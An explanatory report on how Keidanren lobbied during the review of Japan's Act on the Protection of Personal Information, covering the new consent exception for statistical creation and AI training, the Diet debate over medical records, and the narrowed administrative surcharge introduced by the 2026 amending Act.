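# Keidanren's lobbying on Japan's personal data law and AI training data

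## Keidanren and the review of Japan's personal data law

Keidanren (the Japan Business Federation), Japan's largest business federation, lobbied throughout the review of the country's general personal data law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). The review began in November 2023 and ended with an amending Act in July 2026. Keidanren wanted companies to be allowed to use personal data without each person's consent in more situations, including AI development. It also opposed two new means of enforcement. One was administrative surcharges, which a regulator can order a lawbreaker to pay without a criminal trial. The other was court actions in which an approved consumer organisation represents many people at once.

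The federation was founded in August 1946 to rebuild the economy after the war. In 2002 it merged with Nikkeiren, an employers' federation that dealt with labour relations. According to Keidanren's *ANNUAL REPORT 2026* (2026), its members on 1 April 2026 were 1,580 companies, 150 associations and 33 special members. Most of the companies are large, and most of the associations represent an industry or a region. Its officers include executives of NTT, Sony, Fujitsu, Toyota and Hitachi.

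Keidanren's Digital Economy Promotion Committee handles data policy, and its planning subcommittee wrote Keidanren's long comments on the review in April 2025. Keidanren also works with the government in this field. In June 2025, Keidanren and the Digital Agency, the government body in charge of digital policy, set up a public-private council on data sharing.

### The law before the amendment

Under the APPI, which dates from 2003, a company can generally collect and use personal data without consent, as long as it specifies a purpose of use, makes it known and stays within it. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), a company needs consent to collect sensitive personal information (such as a medical history or a criminal record), to give personal data to another organisation (third-party provision), to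 send data abroad, and to change the stated purpose. There were exceptions, including for protecting life or public health, but a company could rely on those two only where consent was difficult to obtain.

The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), is an independent body that also drafts amendments to the law. It explained the reasoning behind these rules in an annex to *「個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しの検討の充実に向けた視点」に関するヒアリングの概要について* (2024), a summary of hearings it held late that year. Companies are supposed to govern themselves while the people whose data they hold monitor them through notices, published purposes and requests for consent. Monitoring becomes very hard once data passes to another organisation, so the law forbids the transfer unless the person agrees or an exception applies. Much of the later argument was about whether anyone needs to monitor a use of data that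 never affects the person.

The PPC could recommend that a company change its conduct and then order it to, but it could not impose money penalties for the breach itself. Criminal penalties for breaking the handling rules applied only if the company carried on after an order. The PPC's overview of the review, *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2025), describes a website that published the names and addresses of bankrupt people alongside map data. The operator ignored an order to take the site down, and the PPC filed a criminal complaint.

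The 2020 amendment, in full force since April 2022, requires the government to review the law every three years and to act on the result if it sees a need. Keidanren had also lobbied during the previous review. In *Society 5.0 の実現に向けた個人データ保護と活用のあり方* (October 2019), it urged extreme caution about surcharges and argued that breach reports did not need to be compulsory, since many companies already responded properly without a legal duty. The 2020 amendment left out surcharges but made breach reports compulsory.

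### Five requests from eight business groups

The PPC opened the new review on 15 November 2023 and began hearing organisations later that month. Keidanren put in its own paper, Keidanren's *個人情報保護法の3年ごと見直しに対する意見* (2024), at the end of January 2024. On 4 April it published a joint opinion under the same title with seven other groups: the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, Keizai Doyukai (an association of business executives), the Japan Association of New Economy, and the associations for IT, fintech, the sharing economy and privacy technology. The joint opinion, Keidanren and others' *個人情報保護法の3年ごと見直しに対する意見* (2024), made five requests:

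1. The PPC should sort out and clarify the law's overlapping definitions, among them "personal information", "personal data", "personal-related information" and the separate terms for anonymised and pseudonymised data.
2. A review "around three years later" should replace the mechanical review every three years. It should start with an assessment of earlier amendments and should not presume that a new one is needed.
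3. The PPC should lighten the duty to report data breaches and to notify the people affected.
4. Companies should be able to use data and pass it to third parties without consent in more cases, for example to perform a contract or pursue a legitimate interest.
5. Japan should not introduce surcharges or collective lawsuits into the APPI. The groups were "strongly opposed" to both.

The eight groups' most detailed complaint was about breach reports. A company had to send a first report within three to five days of learning of a breach and a full one within 30 days, or 60 where someone may have acted with a wrongful purpose, according to Baker McKenzie's law-firm briefing *個人情報保護委員会：3年ごと見直しの中間整理を発表* (2024). In wrongful-purpose cases, which include cyberattacks, companies had to report even a possible leak of one person's data. The groups objected that companies had to report unless they could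 be completely certain that no outsider had seen the data. They also pointed out that sending a notice to a contact address that an attacker may have altered can cause a new leak. They asked the PPC to publish an analysis of the reports it had already collected before deciding what to change. The request was reasonable, though the groups gave only examples of the burden and no figures.

On 24 April 2024 the Digital Agency presented *個人情報保護法に関するビジネスの現場からの声* (2024), a collection of views from experts and businesses. It contained some of the same requests as the joint opinion, including new exceptions to consent for contracts and legitimate interests, and a narrower duty to report breaches. The overlap is close, but it doesn't establish that the agency got the ideas from Keidanren.

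### How the review changed course

The PPC published an interim summary on 27 June 2024 and took comments until 29 July. The Japan Association of New Economy, one of Keidanren's co-signatories, repeated a theme of the joint opinion in its response, *「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討の中間整理」に関する意見* (2024). It urged the PPC not to rush and argued that a review every three years does not mean an amendment every three years.

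The PPC received 2,448 comments from 1,731 submitters, according to its *「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討」の今後の検討の進め方について* (2025). Only 72 of the submitters were companies or other organisations, and the other 1,659 were individuals. Generative AI accounted for 1,486 of the comments and surcharges for 52.

On 4 September the PPC wrote that the rules needed updating because the spread of big data and profiling was raising the risks to individuals. On 16 October it adopted a further paper, which noted that business groups in particular wanted the debate to return first to the basic design of the system. The PPC then changed its plans and told its secretariat to hold a new round of hearings on that design. The secretariat heard 11 experts and 17 organisations in November and December, including consumer groups and, on 5 December, Keidanren. A separate study group on surcharges and collective lawsuits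 met seven times between July and December and reported on 25 December.

This is the best evidence that business pressure changed the process, because it comes from the regulator's own account. The substance of the proposals also changed. The interim summary had justified exceptions to consent by their benefit to society. In January 2025, after the hearings, the PPC added a test of whether a use of data directly affects the person concerned. On that basis, it proposed dropping the consent requirement for statistical creation (producing statistics or general analysis from data, which can include AI training) and relaxing the duty to notify people of breaches.

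It is harder to say how much of that was due to Keidanren. The PPC itself had raised the idea of a direct-effect test with the participants in October. According to the hearing summary, most of those who commented on AI training thought the individual's involvement unnecessary, but the summary does not attribute views to speakers. Academics and technical bodies also took part in the hearings.

Keidanren claimed some credit for the proposals that the PPC completed on 5 March 2025. In its response of 15 April, *「個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方（案）について」に対する意見* (2025), it welcomed them as having come "also in response to Keidanren's requests" and wrote that the debate had at last reached its starting line, 17 months after the review began. It left surcharges and collective lawsuits for separate discussion. Nine days later the PPC reproduced this praise almost word for word in an unattributed digest of comments,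 but without the clause about Keidanren's requests. In the same digest, one commenter doubted that hearings of "stakeholders" would give civil society its proper weight, and reminded the PPC that it is supposed to be independent. Another thought that bringing consumer groups into the discussion had been an important improvement.

The review also ran late. In July 2024 Baker McKenzie reported that the aim was to amend the law in 2025. In June 2025 the Cabinet was still only calling for a bill at an early date, and the PPC did not settle its policy until 9 January 2026, in *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026). The extra hearings probably caused some of the delay. The PPC was also coordinating its work with a wider government review of data use in medicine, finance and industry, which began in December 2024 and probably also contributed to the delay. Keidanren had access to that review too. The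 minutes of its expert panel, デジタル行財政改革会議's *第16回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2026), list a Keidanren managing director among the attendees on 27 January 2026, when the PPC's secretary-general was the guest speaker.

The Cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026, the lower house of the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed it on 26 May and the upper house on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026. Some of the criminal provisions take effect on 17 January 2027. The main part, including the new exceptions to consent and the surcharge, takes effect on a date the Cabinet must choose. The lawyer Watanabe (2026), in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, gives the latest possible date as 16 July 2028, while A&O Shearman gives 17 July. The earlier date fits the wording of the Act, under which the two-year limit runs from the day of promulgation itself.

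### Definitions, breaches, children and faces

The 2026 amending Act does not meet two of the joint opinion's requests. It adds new categories to the definitions, such as "contactable personal-related information" (phone numbers, email addresses and online identifiers that someone can use to reach a person) and "specified biometric personal information". It also provides for another review every three years.

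On breach notices, children's data and facial feature data, the Act largely follows the proposals of March 2025, including parts that Keidanren had criticized in its April opinion. Keidanren welcomed the plan to let companies skip notifying people when a breach poses little risk to them, but questioned what the alternative measures that the PPC wanted in exchange would protect if the risk was so small. The Act includes both the exemption and the alternative measures. For children, Keidanren called age checks on every service excessive, wanted self-declaration to be the normal method, and asked the PPC to consider an age limit of 13, as in the United States, as an alternative to its proposed 16. It also wanted children to be able to stop the use of their data only in cases such as a violation of the law by the company. The Act sets the limit at 16, requires consent from a parent or other legal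 representative in principle, and allows stop requests without a violation, subject to exceptions such as serious disruption to the business. The method of checking age is still undecided, and Watanabe reports that the government will address it in guidelines. On facial feature data, which are facial measurements that a machine can use to identify someone, Keidanren warned that a vague definition would lead companies to abandon products, and that stop requests without a violation could be too costly to handle. The Act allows such requests, again with exceptions. It also requires companies to tell people beforehand that they handle such data and why, and excludes the data from the opt-out system, under which a company may pass data on unless the person objects. Ordinary photographs fall outside the new rules, but that was already the PPC's position in March 2025, before Keidanren commented.

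## Using personal data for AI training without consent

The 2026 amending Act's main new exception to consent covers creating statistics, including AI training. It lets a company pass personal data to another organisation, or collect sensitive personal information that is already public, if the data are used for nothing else. The eight groups did not request this exception in their joint opinion of April 2024, which did not mention AI or statistics. In April 2025 Keidanren asked the PPC to widen its proposed version of the exception.

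### What counts as statistical creation

Watanabe divides the Act's definition into five tests. The activity must start from a large amount of information. It must extract items from that information and classify, compare or otherwise analyse them. The result must describe a trend or characteristic of the whole, and it must not be information about an individual. Finally, the PPC's rules must list that type of activity as posing little risk to people's rights and interests. An analysis of what 100,000 people buy can pass these tests, but a judgement about one person's creditworthiness can't.

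The Act does not name generative AI, but the government confirmed in the Diet that AI development can qualify. Whether it does depends on the stage of development, according to Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (2026) in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*. Pre-training a large language model probably qualifies, because the model learns general patterns of language. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, may qualify if it adds general knowledge of a field, but may not if it adapts the model to particular people's tastes or past behaviour. Personal data that someone types into a prompt, or that a system looks up while answering, need a different legal basis.

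The Act removes an obstacle to using data already on the web. The consent rule for sensitive personal information, which is still in force, covers even public pages, and developers cannot realistically ask every person whose illness or conviction appears somewhere in billions of them. In June 2023 the PPC warned OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, not to collect such information without consent, and told it to delete or de-identify any it found before turning the material into a training set. Under the Act, a developer can collect sensitive information without consent if the information is public at the time and the developer publishes its name and what it intends to do. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues expect the other precautions in the warning to remain a practical guide.

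Passing data to another organisation is the broader part of the exception, because the data need not be public. They can include sensitive information such as medical records. The main conditions are these:

- The recipient needs the data for statistical creation and has no other purpose for them.
- Both sides publish their names and a description of the work in advance, and the recipient keeps this information public for as long as it handles the data.
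- A written or electronic agreement states that the transfer relies on this exception.
- The recipient uses the data only for the published work and, with narrow exceptions, does not pass them on.

A recipient abroad must also have a system for handling data that meets Japanese standards. Misusing the data can lead to an administrative surcharge.

### The PPC's reasoning

The exception depends on a view of what consent is for. For the hearings in late 2024, the PPC's secretariat listed four risks to an individual: someone may evaluate the person and act on the result, someone may approach the person directly, others may learn something private, and the person may lose control over their own data. The direct-effect test that the PPC adopted after the hearings appears in a set of slides, *事務局ヒアリングを踏まえて短期的に検討すべき追加論点について* (2025). For AI training the argument runs as follows:

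1. Consent lets people guard against the effects that a use of their data could have on them.
2. A statistic, or the set of numerical parameters that makes up a trained model, no longer corresponds to any particular person.
3. If the data serve no other purpose, the use has no direct effect on the person, so consent is unnecessary.

The Act has so many rules about what happens after a transfer because of the condition in the third step. Without those rules, a company could obtain records for training and then use those records to select customers.

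The argument is strongest for the first two risks, evaluation and direct approaches. It is weaker for privacy, because staff at the receiving company may be able to read the records before any statistic or model exists. It also does little to address the concerns of people who value control over their data for its own sake. Most participants in the hearings considered all four risks relevant and wanted the PPC to balance them.

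### Can a model give personal data away?

The second step also faces a technical objection. Language models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them word for word, so a model trained on personal data may later output some of that data. In *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (2026), Watanabe reports that expert witnesses raised this problem in both houses of the Diet, arguing that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) does not anonymise the data. An attacker might recover personal data from the model, or work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set (membership inference). If the training set came from a cancer clinic, knowing that someone's record was in it would be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

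The government replied that the risk was extremely low. It said statistical creation requires developers to process data until they are no longer information about individuals, which goes further than the existing categories of pseudonymised and anonymised data require. The PPC's rules would require measures against restoring the original data, and anyone who restored them improperly would already be breaking the law.

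Part of this reply is true only by definition. A model that reveals patients' records fails the Act's test, but the test doesn't stop a model from memorising them, and a developer may discover the problem only after release. The legal consequences are also unsettled. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues point out that licensing a trained model to a customer could raise the question of whether the developer has illegally passed on data, depending on how much of the original data remains in the model or can be recovered from it.

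Developers can reduce the risk with techniques such as differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result, and federated learning, which leaves the data with each hospital or company and shares only updates to the model. The government promised to study such techniques and encourage their use, but the Act requires none of them. So the PPC's second premise holds for an ordinary statistical table, except where groups are very small, but it holds for a model only if the developer has taken precautions and checked that they work.

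### What Keidanren asked for

To support their request for contract and legitimate-interest exceptions, the eight groups complained in April 2024 that the existing exceptions were so narrow that they seriously obstructed the use of data. (Under EU law, a legitimate interest allows an organisation to process data for its own ends unless the person's interests outweigh them.) They gave three main examples:

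- Someone who books a hotel through a website obviously expects the hotel to receive their details. Asking for consent anyway adds to "consent fatigue".
- Companies needed consent to share data about impersonation, card fraud and similar abuse, although asking the person concerned makes little sense when the purpose is to stop fraud.
- The public-health exception covered some research by drug companies but not product development, and its conditions ruled out patents.

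The groups also suggested supervising the organisations that manage and use data as an alternative to consent, and cited the EU's plans for sharing health data. The examples are persuasive, but each supports a specific exception rather than a general one based on legitimate interests. The groups did not explain who would weigh a company's interest against the individual's.

In April 2025 Keidanren commented on a PPC proposal that limited the exception to "general and generic" results. It wanted those words deleted, arguing that they were hard to define and that there was no need to restrict the type of result once it no longer corresponded to any individual. It also said it was unclear which AI development would qualify, and asked the PPC to specify this so that companies could tell whether they were allowed to share data. For example, it wanted the PPC to state that sorting medical data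 by disease or treatment to describe a disease would qualify.

Keidanren also objected to the ban on onward provision. It argued that if a second recipient guaranteed to use the data only for statistical creation, the risk to individuals would be as small as with the first. This follows from the PPC's own reasoning about direct effects. But every extra copy could be leaked or misused, and a longer chain of recipients makes it harder to check that nobody is using the data for something else.

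Keidanren was concerned that having to publish the name of every recipient each time would discourage companies from sharing data, so it asked for broader descriptions. It added that companies testing an idea before launch may need to keep their partners secret, and suggested that the provider could supervise the recipient instead. People would then have no way of finding out that their data had been transferred, and would have to rely on a provider that may profit from the transfer. For sensitive information that was already public, Keidanren wanted no duty to publish, as long as companies managed the data strictly. It saw little reason to treat such information differently from other personal information when the aim was to make statistics.

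Finally, the PPC had proposed an exception for transfers "indispensable" to performing a contract. Keidanren wanted the exception to cover transfers that were "necessary" and reasonably foreseeable to the person, with economic efficiency taken into account. It argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not require transfers to be indispensable. The GDPR's text does use "necessary", but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2023, in a case involving Meta, that this means "objectively indispensable" to a purpose integral to the contract. European law therefore gives Keidanren less support than it claimed.

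The table compares these requests with the Act.

| Request | Outcome | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for performing a contract (2024) | Partly granted | Companies need no consent where a use clearly does not go against the person's will, given how they obtained the data. PPC rules will set the scope. |
| Exception for legitimate interests (2024) | Refused | There is no general exception. The existing ones for life, property and public health now also cover cases with reasonable grounds for not obtaining consent. |
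| Delete "general and generic" (2025) | Partly granted | The definition does not contain the words, but the result must still describe a trend or characteristic. |
| Specify which AI development qualifies (2025) | Left to PPC rules | The definition does not mention AI. |
| Allow onward provision (2025) | Refused | A recipient cannot use the exception to pass the data on. |
| Lighten publication duties (2025) | Refused | Both sides must publish their names and the content of the work. PPC rules will set the details. |
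| Collect public sensitive information without a publication duty (2025) | Refused | Collection needs no consent, as the PPC had already proposed, but the duty to publish remains. |
| Relax "indispensable" to "necessary" (2025) | Left to PPC rules | The test is whether the use is clearly not against the person's will. |

The new provisions address two of the joint opinion's examples more fully than the table indicates. Watanabe gives hotel bookings as a typical case for the new contract exception and expects the "reasonable grounds" wording to help companies share information about fraud.

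### Named medical records in the Diet

Twenty-two organisations, including Keidanren, and eight experts had commented on the PPC's plans by 16 April 2025. According to the PPC's summary of the comments, the other organisations included the national associations of doctors, dentists and pharmacists, several consumer groups and the bar federation. The summary does not show what each of them objected to. In the Diet, the exception became the most disputed part of the bill.

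On 12 May 2026 opposition members of the lower house asked whether organisations could share unpublished medical histories, with names attached, without the patients' consent. The government confirmed that they could, if the purpose was statistical creation. Recipients could include public bodies, companies and sole traders. The Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party, repeatedly demanded that hospitals remove names and addresses first. The minister refused to require this in every case. He or she argued that names are easy to remove from a structured database, but that many records are free text or otherwise unstructured, and that the burden on hospitals would be heavy.

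The government offered a narrower safeguard. Since a recipient must need the data, it would be illegal to hand over names that are clearly unnecessary and easy to delete. But this leaves names in the records where they are hardest to remove.

Critics also found it odd that the bill would make the general personal data law looser than the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, a special law under which only certified operators may handle medical data for research and development. The government answered that the two laws had different purposes and that requiring certification would discourage the use of data. On medical confidentiality, the health ministry said that meeting the new conditions would count in a doctor's favour but would not automatically make a disclosure lawful.

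In the upper house, Communist member Mikishi Daimon argued on 17 June that the law should restrain human rights violations by AI and not leave this to companies, the party newspaper Shimbun Akahata reported in *ＡＩの人権侵害 規制を* (2026). On 8 July the committee rejected an amendment from the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze that would have excluded sensitive information from the exception, then passed the bill unchanged.

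Committees in both houses attached supplementary resolutions, which are not legally binding but guide the PPC when it writes the rules. Watanabe reproduces them in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (2026). The lower house asked for reliable measures against identifying people, but warned against interpreting statistical creation so narrowly that it shrinks in practice, which is close to Keidanren's position. The upper house asked only for an "appropriate" interpretation. It told the PPC to consider the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive information, to make sensitive data a priority for supervision, and to clarify how the exception fits with doctors' confidentiality. It also wanted the contract exception kept to the minimum and described it as covering what is clearly necessary and unavoidable, which is closer to the PPC's "indispensable" than to Keidanren's "necessary".

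### The PPC's draft rules

The PPC began work on the rules soon after the Act passed. In August 2026 it produced an overview of what the Act leaves to cabinet orders and rules, listed in the e-Gov Data Portal as *政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026). On 1 October its secretariat set out draft principles for creating statistics in *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026). Under the draft, an organisation would need systems to prevent use for other purposes, prevent illegal transfers, keep the data secure, stop anyone from restoring the originals, and delete data it no longer needs. Before handing data over, a provider would have to remove any high-risk data the recipient does not need, if it could do so without technical difficulty. The draft also calls it desirable for the two sides to confirm and record which data items the work requires.

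The secretariat wants publication to be transparent and easy to search. According to *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026), the draft would put each data-sharing deal, with both parties' names, on a web page that search engines can read. This is nearly the opposite of the broad descriptions Keidanren wanted. Keidanren's part in this stage is unclear, although in April 2025 it asked the PPC for close dialogue with business on the law, rules and guidelines. The upper house's resolution requires the PPC to hear a wide range of opinions before it decides.

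### Example: a hospital and a diagnostic model

Under the rules still in force, a hospital that wants to give scans and patient records to a company training a model to detect pancreatic cancer generally needs each patient's consent. It could anonymise the records, but this costs money and loses detail. It could hire the company to analyse the data on its behalf, which requires no consent, but then the company could not use the data for its own products. It could also go through a certified operator under the medical data law.

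Under the 2026 amending Act, a hospital can give a company patient records to train an AI model without the patients' consent. The hospital and the company must publish their own names and the nature of the work, and sign an agreement. The hospital must remove patients' names if they are clearly unnecessary and easy to delete. The minister, a former emergency doctor, gave pancreatic cancer images as an example of data that don't need names. The company can train a model on the general signs of a disease, but it can't build profiles of the patients or give their records to another developer. The exception doesn't cover using the finished model to diagnose a new patient, because the result is information about that patient. The hospital's doctors must also satisfy their duty of confidentiality.

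Keidanren's proposal would not have required consent either. It would have kept the agreement between the hospital and the company, though Keidanren wanted it to be less burdensome. Keidanren's opinion did not discuss removing names. The hospital could have published a broader description without naming the company each time, and the company could have passed the records to a second developer that accepted the same restrictions. A patient could find out which company had received their records under the Act, but might not have been able to under Keidanren's proposal.

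## Administrative surcharges

The 2026 amending Act lets the PPC order a surcharge, without a criminal trial, for a breach of the APPI itself. Keidanren had argued against such a power since at least 2019. The surcharge differs from both a criminal fine and the fines European regulators impose, although PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* calls it an "administrative fine".

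A criminal fine requires a prosecution and a conviction, and its size need not reflect what the offender earned. A commenter in the PPC's digest of comments cited a business that paid a ¥3 million fine under Japan's law on sales practices and kept illegal gains of several billion yen. The surcharge is meant to take away such gains. According to A&O Shearman, the amount corresponds to the money or other consideration the company received for the violation.

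Under the GDPR, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches, even if the company earned nothing from them. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €400 million. In Japan, the same company would owe only what it received for the violation.

### Keidanren's case

During the previous review, Keidanren wrote in *「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討の中間整理」への意見* (Keidanren, May 2019) that it saw little need for surcharges or heavier criminal penalties. Its reasons were that the PPC's guidance was already correcting violations and that the PPC had never had to issue a recommendation or an order. It also feared that tougher penalties would discourage companies from using personal data.

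The joint opinion of April 2024 used the same two reasons to reach a firmer conclusion:

1. Companies comply with the APPI, since the PPC has hardly ever issued an order.
2. A surcharge could discourage companies, including small ones, from using personal data.
3. Japan should therefore not introduce one.

Keidanren's position had hardened since 2019, although the evidence for it had weakened. The PPC had issued recommendations from 2019 and an order in 2022, so its use of these powers had gone from "never" to "hardly ever".

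Keidanren's April 2025 opinion left surcharges for separate discussion and neither repeated nor withdrew its 2024 opposition. The PPC's digest from the same month contains much stronger unattributed statements, including one "strongly" opposing surcharges, but they may not be Keidanren's. One general comment in the digest, which calls for careful study of any tightening of the rules, closely matches the Japan Association of New Economy's opinion of 15 April 2025.

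### Do rare orders show that companies comply?

An order normally follows only when a company has ignored a recommendation, so the number of orders shows how many companies refused to stop but is a poor measure of how many broke the law.

The cases that the PPC's secretariat used to design the surcharge illustrate the difference. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues describe five of them in *個人情報保護法における課徴金制度の導入* (2025):

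- A job-search service estimated how likely individual students were to turn down job offers, and supplied the estimates to employers without the students' consent. The PPC issued a recommendation.
- The website that mapped bankrupt people ignored both a recommendation and an order.
- Facebook user data collected through a personality quiz reached a British analysis company. The PPC gave Facebook guidance, its mildest response.
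- Brokers sold lists of names to a buyer they knew was reselling to lawbreakers, and deliberately avoided asking how the lists would be used. They also received guidance.
- A worker who maintained a call-centre company's systems repeatedly took personal data between 2013 and 2023, affecting about 9.28 million people. The PPC issued recommendations to the company and to the affiliate that employed the worker.

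Only the bankruptcy website received an order. The call-centre case also shows that a violation can go unnoticed for a long time. A client warned the company of a possible leak, but the company's internal investigation found nothing, and the facts came out only after the police investigated the affiliate.

The secretariat picked these cases because they were serious, so they don't show how common violations are. Keidanren may be right that most companies comply, but the joint opinion's only evidence was the number of orders, which can't establish this.

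The PPC would have had a reason to want surcharges even if every company had stopped violating the law when told to, because guidance does not take back the money earned from a violation. Wakai, Naka and Kawakami explain in *「個人情報保護法のいわゆる3年ごと見直しに関する検討会の報告書」について* (2025) that companies could keep this money and that criminal penalties did too little to deter them.

### Would a surcharge discourage lawful uses of data?

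If companies comply, as the joint opinion claimed, few would have to pay a surcharge. The fear of a chilling effect therefore depends on companies being unsure what the law requires. A company that can't tell whether a use of data is legal may drop it, even if a court would have approved it. The joint opinion's complaint about the APPI's overlapping definitions gives this argument some support.

A supporter of surcharges replied in the PPC's digest that the United States uses data more than any other country, even though companies there face civil penalties under the Federal Trade Commission Act and California's privacy law. The supporter added that without a surcharge, global companies might put the interests of people in Japan last.

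The American example shows that companies can use data heavily despite penalties. It doesn't show that penalties never discourage data use, since American companies might use even more without them. The United States also has no general federal law requiring consent before a company passes data on, so companies there have fewer ways to break the law by accident. A better test would compare companies in one country before and after it introduced penalties, but neither side cited such a study.

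The joint opinion gave no examples or figures for small companies. The Act exempts violations that affect 1,000 people or fewer, which will protect many local businesses. But the exemption depends on the number of people affected, not the company's size, so a start-up with a popular app could easily exceed the limit.

### The study group's report

The study group on surcharges and collective lawsuits had seven members: three law professors, a practising lawyer, a PPC commissioner, a consumer representative and a think tank researcher. Three business groups (Keidanren, the Japan Association of New Economy and the IT federation) and three consumer groups also took part. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues thought that most members favoured a surcharge and that the business groups were on the defensive. They do not attribute any particular argument to Keidanren.

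The group's December 2024 report recorded both positions and outlined how a surcharge could work if Japan introduced one, with limits to avoid excessive regulation. The outline covered two kinds of violation. One was making money from illegally transferred, used or collected data. The other was a large leak caused by poor security, where the company had earned nothing directly but had saved the cost of protecting the data.

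The table compares these designs with the Act, as A&O Shearman describes it.

| | Report: making money from illegal handling | Report: leaks | 2026 amending Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Illegal third-party provision, improper use, use beyond the stated purpose, or use of illegally collected data | Poor security that leads to a leak | Illegal third-party provision, certain improper uses, improper collection, or breach of the rules on statistical creation |
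| Payment received | Required | Not required | Required |
| Fault | Lack of due care | Serious lack of due care | Lack of reasonable care |
| Harm | Violation of a person's rights or interests, or a concrete risk of one | Same | Significant harm |
| People affected | 1,000 or more | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Amount | Everything received, or possibly more | A percentage of sales during the violation | Corresponds to what the company received |

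The biggest change is that the Act has no surcharge for leaks, which could have cost ordinary companies the most. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues had expected hacking incidents to pass the 1,000-person threshold easily, and warned that a surcharge based on sales could be enormous. A&O Shearman's list of violations subject to surcharges also omits use beyond the stated purpose, such as using customer data for undisclosed targeted advertising. The Act does add a surcharge for breaches of the new rules on statistical creation.

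Keidanren failed to prevent the surcharge, but the version that became law is much narrower than the one the study group discussed. Business opposition may have contributed to the narrowing, though nothing in these documents links it to Keidanren in particular.

### Three examples

For example, a broker might sell the names and addresses of 5,000 people for ¥500,000, without their consent or a valid exception, to a buyer who uses them for telephone sales. This would be an illegal third-party provision for which the broker received money, and it would affect more than 1,000 people. If the broker made no serious attempt to check whether the sale was legal, it also failed to take reasonable care. The study group's report gives a buyer's use of illegally supplied names and addresses as an example of harm, but the PPC would still have to show that the harm was significant. If it did, the surcharge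 would be about ¥500,000.

The broker would owe no surcharge if the list had contained 900 people, even if all of them had a stigmatised disease. According to Wakai, Naka and Kawakami, a member of the study group raised this problem. The limit was meant to let the PPC concentrate its staff on large cases.

Suppose a retailer ignores warnings about its security, and hackers steal the card details of 50,000 customers. The retailer owes no surcharge, because poor security is not on the list of violations and nobody paid the retailer for the leak. The PPC can still order it to improve its security. Under the study group's design, a retailer with annual sales of ¥1 billion and two years of poor security would have paid ¥20 million at a rate of 1%. That rate is only illustrative, because the group did not settle on one. Comparable Japanese laws use rates between 1% and 10%.

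The call-centre company would have escaped too, although its case was the model for the surcharge on leaks.

**A company trains a model on data obtained by deceit.** A company runs an online quiz and promises that the answers will stay private. It then uses the answers of 200,000 people to train a model that predicts personality. Collecting data by deceit is improper collection, which is on the list, and the exception for statistical creation doesn't excuse it. Whether the company owes a surcharge depends mainly on how it makes money:

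- If it uses the model only to improve its own products, it may have received no payment for the violation, and would then owe nothing.
- If an advertiser paid it to collect the answers and build the model, the link between the payment and the violation is much clearer.
- If it sells subscriptions to a model trained on the quiz and many other sources, someone has to decide whether any of the subscription revenue counts as payment for the violation, and how much.

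The PPC would also have to show significant harm. In its examples, the study group counted it as harm when a business went beyond the stated purpose to infer traits that people would want to keep private, but not when it supplied data that the recipient couldn't use to identify or contact anyone. It would therefore be easier to penalise the company for a model it applies to the quiz-takers themselves than for one that has only learned general patterns. The company could also be prosecuted under the Act's new criminal offences for improper acquisition.

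### Why taking away the gain deters weakly

A surcharge equal to the gain would remove the incentive to break the law if the PPC caught every violation. The study group's report acknowledged that the PPC won't, because these violations often happen out of sight of the people affected.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a company can earn ¥10 million from an illegal sale at no cost, and the PPC detects one such sale in five. If the surcharge equals the gain, the company pays ¥2 million on average and keeps ¥8 million. In general, if the gain is *G* and the probability of detection is *p*, the expected profit is *G* − *pG* = (1 − *p*)*G*, which is positive whenever detection is less than certain. To remove the expected profit, the surcharge would have to be *G*/*p*, which is ¥50 million in this example.

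The study group considered surcharges larger than the gain. It suggested charging 1.5 times the normal amount to a company that had paid a surcharge in the previous ten years, and reducing the amount for companies that report their own violations. A&O Shearman's summary of the Act mentions neither measure. In the example, a multiplier of 1.5 would lower the expected profit only to ¥7 million, and would remove it only if the PPC caught at least two in three violations.

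The surcharge is more effective against companies with high costs, because the study group meant it to be based on the whole payment received, without deducting expenses. If the company had spent ¥9 million to earn its ¥10 million, its profit would be ¥1 million and the average surcharge ¥2 million, so the sale would no longer be worthwhile. But a list of names costs almost nothing to copy, so the surcharge is likely to be weakest against the brokers it is supposed to stop. Criminal penalties and damage to a company's reputation also deter sales, though a broker that sells to fraudsters has little reputation to lose.

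The same arithmetic weakens Keidanren's argument about lawful uses. A company that misjudges the law risks losing only what it received for that use of data. That may still be a serious loss for a business with high costs and thin margins, but it is far smaller than the risk under the GDPR.

### One package or two?

Supporters also argued that Japan should not relax the consent rules without stronger sanctions. One commenter in the PPC's digest called the proposals a balanced package, reasoning that the PPC was moving from checks before a company uses data to control afterwards, which works only if violations have consequences. Without sanctions and compensation, the commenter argued, consumers would lose trust and the use of data would suffer. Another pointed out that nobody can verify in advance that a recipient will use data only for statistics, so the recipient needs a reason to keep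 its promise.

Business opponents in the digest replied that Japan had not yet built a system that encouraged the use of data, and that a surcharge at this stage would only discourage companies further. Others said that the PPC had not explained which violations the existing measures failed to deter, and that if the real problem was brokers who supply criminals, the surcharge should be limited to them. Keidanren's April 2025 opinion treated surcharges and the use of data separately.

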